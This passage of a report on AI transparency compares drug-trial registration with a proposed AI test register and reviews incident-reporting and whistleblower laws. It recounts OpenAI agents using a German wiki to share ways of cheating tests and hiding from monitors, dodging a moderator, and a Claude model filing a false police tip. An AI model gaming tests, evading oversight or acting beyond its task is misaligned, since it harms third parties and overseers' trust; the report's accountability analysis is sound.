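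Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their list had first received funding before 2000, when the register opened. Many of the researchers probably registered their outcomes after the trial was under way, so registration may have held them to a choice they had already made. Null results are also common in the biggest trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

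Turner's team studied antidepressants again in 2022, using 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs. The inflation in effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

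| Negative trials of the newer antidepressants | Accurately reported in a journal | Misleadingly reported | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a register number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without a register number (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The table, derived from the trial list in the 2022 study, fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to hide. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may mainly reflect its developers' choices. Trials without a registration number may also be older, from a time when fewer companies published bad results. Registration made the two misleadingly reported trials easy to find, but it didn't prevent the misleading reporting. Both were reported in a single article on desvenlafaxine, which pooled the two negative trials and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, so that the combined result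 looked positive.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement. They add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of it anyway.

### How many sponsors comply

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under the Final Rule by 16 September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all, leaving 1,523 with no results. The share that met the deadline stopped improving in July 2018.

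After adjusting for other differences, the odds that a drug company reported on time were about three times those of a university or similar sponsor. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The number of trials a sponsor had run made an even bigger difference, probably because large organisations employ people to handle the paperwork. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported, which may mean that companies' missing results are more often deliberate.

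Results missing from a trial register may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results on the register for only 46%, but within five years they had made results public somewhere for 81%. The record is better for studies that the FDA requires, or that companies promise, when it approves a drug. RAPS reported in July 2026, in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the vast majority of the results.

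The FDA became more active in 2026, sending reminders on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, and the agency's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The estimate can't support that accusation by itself, because it includes all missing results, whether favourable or not.

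An independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the difference on a badly written law that forces FDA staff to search through files to decide whether a trial is covered. The tracker is probably the one DeVito's team set up, in which case the missing share has fallen from 36% since 2019. Part of that fall may come from old trials that reported years late. Delays remain common. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer than a year on average to post results.

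The FDA has hardly used its stronger powers. In April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices sent since 2013 and eight formal notices sent since 2021. In July, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October. In a pre-notice to Duchesnay, FDA staff asked about missing results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

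Campaigners petitioned the agency to impose fines. It agreed to publish its pre-notices but, citing its discretion, refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. A recent Supreme Court decision about penalties that agencies impose through their own proceedings could make fines harder to collect. However, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *ClinicalTrials.gov recent action may signal increased attention from FDA on trial data* (2025) that a listed company may have to tell its shareholders about a formal notice, so a notice can be costly even without a fine.

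British universities had a much worse record than the sponsors in DeVito's count. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of those universities' trials on the US register had no results posted there. It counted only four trials that broke the US law, but the tracker it relied on did not yet reflect that February's court ruling, so the true number was probably much higher. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals instead.

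### What an AI register would list

Compliance in medicine is patchy, but DeVito and colleagues could still count 1,523 missing results because the sponsors had registered the trials. Nobody can produce a similar figure for failed AI pilots or unpublished AI evaluations.

An AI register could list model versions, evaluations or pilots. Model versions are the easiest to list, since developers name and announce most of them, but a list of models wouldn't show how many times each one had been tested. A list of tests that identified the model version in each entry would be more useful. Evaluations are most like drug trials because somebody plans them, runs them and gets a result. Pilots are messier, but they show whether a product works on a customer's real cases.

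Under FDAAA each trial has one responsible party, usually the sponsor, so the FDA knows whom to hold accountable. For an AI evaluation, the natural choice is the organisation that commissions it. For a pilot, the vendor would be a better choice than the customer, even though the customer knows more about how it went. The vendor knows about all of its pilots, whereas a hospital running its only one could easily forget to file a report. In medicine, the sponsors with few trials had the worst record of reporting results. Because the vendor has a motive to make its product look good, the customer should be able to add its own statement.

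| | Drug trial under FDAAA | Possible entry for an AI pilot | Possible entry for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A drug or device for a stated condition | One product on one task at one organisation | One model version with its tools and settings |
| Who must report | Usually the sponsor | The vendor, with a right of reply for the customer | Whoever commissions the test |
| Main outcome | Set in advance, such as a depression score | Errors on real cases, and whether the customer kept the product | The score that would change a decision |
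| End point | Last patient's final measurement | A fixed date, or cancellation if earlier | Last planned test |
| Results due | One year later | Perhaps 90 days later | Perhaps 90 days later |

Such entries would have exposed two of the gaps described earlier without anyone leaking or volunteering the information. The government's red-teaming exercise in 2024 would have shown up as a completed test with an overdue report. The check on computing power that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment would have stayed on the list of planned work, marked as cancelled.

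Developers would object that an entry can reveal an unreleased product or the name of a customer. ClinicalTrials.gov addresses similar worries by keeping some commercially sensitive details in its database without publishing them, and by allowing the temporary delays for unapproved products. An AI register could publish the existence of a pilot at once, describe the customer only as "a hospital", and hold back the results until the product's release or a fixed date, whichever came first. Contracts like Lovable's, which make even the agreement between company and tester confidential, would need an exception for the register.

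A more modest version could collect only the number of pilots each vendor had started, finished and converted into paid contracts. This would reveal no customer names or technical details, but it would give the total number of pilots against which to compare reported successes.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

AI tests offer at least as many ways to pick a flattering result as drug trials do. At Michigan, for example, Epic's newer sepsis model scored well on AUC but poorly on false alarms. If a hospital names its main measure before the pilot, it cannot later choose whichever one suits its opinion of the vendor.

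*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem with whole studies. In its example, a team runs three trials of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. Registration would let readers see that the team had run three.

A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, but a developer testing its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hopes to find none. The developer can easily get that result by testing badly, for instance by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. A register entry for such a test should therefore specify in advance how much effort the testers will make and what score would count as dangerous.

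*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, comes close to this. At a minimum, the report must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether the developer recorded that interpretation before the test, either publicly or with a credible third party. Using a third party would suit tests whose details could help an attacker, and would also make it harder for a developer to raise the danger threshold after its model had crossed the original one.

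### Models that keep changing

A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a vendor can update an AI model in the middle of a pilot. If the error rate falls from 8% to 3% after an update, an average for the whole pilot describes neither version. The entry would need to record the update and give results for each version. A one-year reporting deadline would also be too slow for AI because developers replace their models so often.

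However, frequent releases can be useful to outside researchers. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives the result you want, and a researcher who works with language models has many prompts and settings to try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a way to prevent this. Its researchers ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, including rules for which future models would count. Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear, was used for the main test, and five later models were used for follow-ups. Because the team could not try these models before registering the protocol, it could not have adjusted its choices to suit them.

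Registration protects readers less well when the researcher is the developer, who can try a new model for months before the public knows it exists. Developers also keep changing a system in response to bad results, which is normal engineering but makes the final score hard to interpret. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper about a system that writes personalised content, describes one solution. The team fixed its test data, scoring and stopping rules before the formal test, capped the number of changes it could make to the system, and recorded every failed attempt. A register could apply the same idea by letting developers retry freely while showing how many tries they needed.

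### Uses that nobody planned

A drug trial usually tests whether one treatment helps with one condition. People use the same chatbot to write letters, check contracts and ask about their symptoms, and no register could list every use in advance. A register could cover only tests with a defined task. It would miss the failures that occur in ordinary use, which need some form of incident reporting.

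Even planned tests are far too many to register individually. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after the incidents at Irregular, and a public entry for each would make the important ones hard to find. A compromise, modelled on FDAAA's exemption for phase 1 trials, could let developers run exploratory tests without registering them but require them to register any test they meant to use in a release decision, a system card or an advertisement.

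A developer could get around this compromise by running the test in private, then registering and repeating it only after seeing the model pass. Drug companies have less room to do this because patients, hospitals and an ethics committee know about a trial from the start. A developer can finish an in-house AI evaluation overnight with no outside witness. An auditor with access to the company's computer logs could look for unregistered runs. Until auditors have that access, a register would be much more trustworthy for pilots and commissioned evaluations than for in-house tests, because somebody outside the company knows that they took place.

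### Getting developers to take part

The proposals so far are mostly voluntary and come from researchers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites *Prep-eval*, a 2025 manuscript by Carro, Burnell and colleagues that sets out a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that registration should be compulsory for AI research, and says the field's conferences and journals don't currently require it. Researchers can already use general-purpose registers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, used one and listed where its analysis departed from the registered plan.

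Registration has costs. *Reproducibility* acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

If AI conferences adopted a rule like the medical editors', it would reach academics and those company researchers who want to publish, but not vendors that only want to sell. Large customers could have more influence over those vendors. A hospital group or government department could refuse to consider results from any pilot that the vendor had not registered beforehand. The vendor would then have a commercial reason to register every pilot, since it couldn't know in advance which ones would make good advertising.

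Journals and conferences could also make negative results easier to publish. Under Registered Reports, editors decide whether to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals in various fields offered this by 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, though few leading medical journals did. The system would suit a hospital testing an AI tool, because the staff would know before they started that a failed pilot would still be published.

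The operators of an AI register would have to expect evasion. Some researchers have deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid posting results, according to *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. An AI register could prevent this by treating a test as finished on its planned end date unless the sponsor publicly explained an extension. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, recommends auditing, better data and holding individuals accountable. FDAAA helps auditors by making sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor can't excuse a missing report by saying it entered the wrong date.

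Auditing takes little work if auditors can tell from the register's own data what is due. DeVito's team built a tracker that downloads the whole register, works out which trials are overdue, and publishes a ranking of named sponsors. An organization could rank AI vendors in a similar way without the power to impose fines, but the rules would have to be simple enough for a computer to apply without the file-by-file checks that have slowed the FDA.

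## Laws that require AI incident reports or protect people who make them

A register of planned tests would miss failures in everyday use, but governments have started to require developers to report some of these failures. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union (EU) required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

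These laws put the main duty on the developer. An early user who wants to report a failure has to rely mostly on whistleblower law, which limits a company's power to punish people for reporting.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

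- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

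A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

Developers would have to report few of the failures that early users see under SB 53. If hospitals used a frontier model that recommended wrong drug doses and 60 patients died, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because bad medical advice isn't a weapon, a deliberate crime or an escape from control.

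The public won't see the reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital choosing a product could not use it to find out which products were involved. Readers of the prescription study had the same problem, because it could not name the systems it tested.

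SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. This rule applies to the documents that the law makes developers publish, not to an evaluator's own report, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

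Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so red-teamers may work on a model that has no transparency report. The developer probably does have to publish one if it gives the model to pilot customers for real work.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under the law for failing to do so.

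### New York

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment aligned key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write detailed rules, which may affect how much the public learns.

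New York's shorter deadline may not produce earlier reports than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which says the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer finds strange records on 1 March and takes until 31 March to decide that they show a critical safety incident. Its report to New York is due on 3 April. California's 15 days run from discovery, so if finding the records counts as discovery, its report to California was due on 16 March.

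### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. One covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a form for these reports and says filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

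The Act's own definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It covers an AI failure that leads directly or indirectly to one person's death, so the deaths from wrong doses would count. It also covers failures that lead to serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

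The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, sets more exact deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

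The other set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for loans. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents. Companies that break the reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

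Article 26 of the Act matters more to early users because it puts a duty on customers. A bank that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk lending system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. An NDA can't lawfully stop the bank from making these reports. However, the duty will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

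| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers, and customers who identify an incident |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or misuse of weights, catastrophic harm, some deception | Similar to California's | Any death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | Any death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or rights |
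| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Usually 15 days for providers |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities | National authorities |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, first annual summary due in 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Commission proposed a delay to 2027 and 2028 |

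### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission gained new powers over AI providers in August 2026. In September its spokesperson said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

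The doubt probably comes from Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. A developer could argue that a model that broke out of an internal test was exempt because it was still unreleased. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a regulator could answer that it no longer applied once the model reached someone else's servers.

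Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

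The US Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws such as California's and New York's. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see failures that the developer hadn't reported.

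### What SB 53 offers early users

SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's office must set up the same kind of reporting channel, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

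A beta tester or pilot customer could use this channel, but SB 53 has no provision that stops companies from enforcing an NDA against them for doing so. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. A tester could therefore risk a lawsuit to send a report that nobody reads, although a court might refuse to penalize someone for warning about a catastrophe.

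SB 53 does override contracts for some of the developer's own staff. A *covered employee* is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops covered employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer broke SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their being punished, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

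That definition leaves out customers, beta testers, contractors and evaluators who work for another organisation. It also leaves out most of the developer's staff, although an older California law protects all employees who report lawbreaking to a government agency. None of these provisions lets a covered employee go to the press.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks as employees, so it would have protected a hired red-teamer much better than SB 53 does. The governor vetoed it in 2024, then convened the expert group whose work led to SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

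New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's general labour law has covered individual contractors as well as employees since 2022. It protects them from retaliation if they tell a public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A freelance red-teamer in New York may therefore have more protection than one in California.

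### Whistleblower rules in the EU

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers, if they learned of the breach through work.

People who report a breach don't violate a confidentiality agreement if they have reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal it. They can't give up this right by signing a contract. They normally have to report to the company or an authority first, but may go public if neither takes appropriate action in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

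A self-employed red-teamer would clearly qualify for the directive's protection. METR's staff would have a good case when they work inside a developer, because they get their information through their jobs. A nurse whose hospital is trying out an AI tool also learns about it at work, but the developer isn't her employer, and the directive's list doesn't mention customers. Someone who tests a chatbot at home for fun would probably not qualify.

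The directive also protects only reports about breaches of the law. A useless tool may break no law, in which case the directive would not protect someone who warned other buyers about it.

The code of practice comes closer to what evaluators want. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for assessing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not misuse their access and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would materially increase a systemic risk.

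This is much like the University of California's time limit on sponsors. But it is a promise by the company rather than a right in the evaluator's contract, and an evaluator may struggle to enforce it in court. The promise is also part of the code's rules on monitoring models after release, so it probably doesn't help a red-teamer who signed an NDA to see an unreleased model. Anthropic has signed the code too. Its veto over METR's October review doesn't clearly conflict with the promise, because METR was reviewing a document rather than testing a model.

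### OpenAI's staff agreements

The broadest American protection comes from Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The rule forbids "any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, and gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement as an example.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule.

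Two months earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would release most former employees from the agreements. In June, current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted their complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The employees also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws aren't enough, because those laws concern illegal acts and many of AI's risks aren't yet regulated.

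The SEC rule protects any individual, and the SEC has applied it to customers. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because it had asked clients to sign confidentiality agreements that kept them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. An AI tester should have the same protection, but only for reports of possible securities law violations. A company doesn't break securities law when its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, though it might if it told investors that the chatbot had passed a safety test it had failed. Reports of securities law violations may become more common now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

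A 2016 federal law on trade secrets also gives any individual immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, which most early users have to fear.

### The proposed federal whistleblower law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to the government or inside the company. It would cover reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The second category would address the open letter's objection, because the danger wouldn't have to be illegal. An agreement couldn't waive these rights.

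Hired red-teamers would benefit more than any other early users. Pilot customers and unpaid beta testers would still have to look elsewhere.

| Who signed the NDA | SB 53 | EU directive (breaches of listed laws) | SEC rule (securities law only) | Proposed federal AI act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Developer's other staff | Not covered, but other state law helps | Protected | Protected | Protected |
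| Freelance red-teamer | Not covered | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Evaluator employed by another organisation | Not covered | Probably protected | Protected | Uncertain |
| Employee of a pilot customer | Not covered | Uncertain | Protected | Probably not covered |
| Unpaid beta tester | Not covered | Probably not covered | Protected | Probably not covered |
| Pilot customer as an organisation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

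Organisations that pilot AI products have the least protection because whistleblower laws protect individuals. A hospital testing certified record software can rely on the federal rule for such software, and customers in the EU will be able to rely on their duty to report serious incidents in high-risk systems. For most other AI products, an organisation has only the confidentiality exceptions its lawyers negotiated.

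### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents spent about two months in 2026 using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they swapped tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI was testing them on and on hiding what they did from human monitors. Anyone can edit the site, and the agents made more than 15,000 edits.

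Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, dates the agents' first posts there to 24 May. A volunteer moderator began deleting the spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly in early July.

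The public learned of this on 4 September, 74 days after the main activity stopped. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They gave their report to Reuters. According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had probably noticed in June, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company.

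OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so the only category that could apply is the one for deceiving the developer. The agents shared ways to avoid monitoring, and the tests don't seem to have been designed to provoke this, so the incident arguably meets part of that definition. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably argue that cheating on tests doesn't. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events. New York's law wasn't in force, and its definitions are similar, so it probably wouldn't have required a report either.

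The position in the EU is less clear. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories neatly. The agents didn't have to break in because the wiki was open to everyone, and the main harm was the moderator's lost time. OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the story broke. The Commission was investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

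Members of Congress had less success. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach.

The company also argued that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out a voluntary standard and included six of the company's own reports. A company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been filling the site with spam, so the lack of one doesn't explain OpenAI's 74 days of silence, though it may explain why OpenAI was unsure how to report the incident.

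### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

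CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the event. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, and that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It isn't clear how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

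SB 53 would not have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and the model wasn't deceiving Anthropic. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may also fall below the law's computing threshold, in which case the law only encourages developers to report. The EU's rules almost certainly didn't require a report either, because the site treated the tip as spam and it caused no serious harm. If detectives had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent person, the case for reporting it would have been much stronger, even though the model would have made the same mistake.

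No user's contract caused the delay in either case. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models and decided when to disclose the incidents, so a law protecting testers from NDAs would have made no difference unless a tester had been watching. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the Philadelphia police spoke publicly within days of hearing from the company.

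## Confidential reporting in aviation and proposals for AI

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Both the crew and air traffic control had made mistakes. In October, a United Airlines crew had survived a similar incident. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

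That warning stayed inside United without an NDA. The pilots reported the problem through the channel they had, much as a beta tester fills in a developer's feedback form, and only their own company learned from it. TWA's pilots never got a warning, though one might not have saved Flight 514.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976, the FAA and NASA replaced it with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA still runs.

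### How the aviation system works

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who has made a mistake has good reason not to tell it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this would make people less likely to trust the reporting programme, and asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the programme and grants the immunity that encourages people to use it.

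Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can file confidential reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing a report after clipping a corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on a busier day.

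According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. An analyst may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people or companies involved. It cuts off the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date, returns it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The FAA may not ask who was involved, and NASA no longer has any names after this process.

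The immunity is narrower than its reputation. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
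- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The protection therefore covers near misses and honest mistakes, which the authorities might otherwise never hear about.

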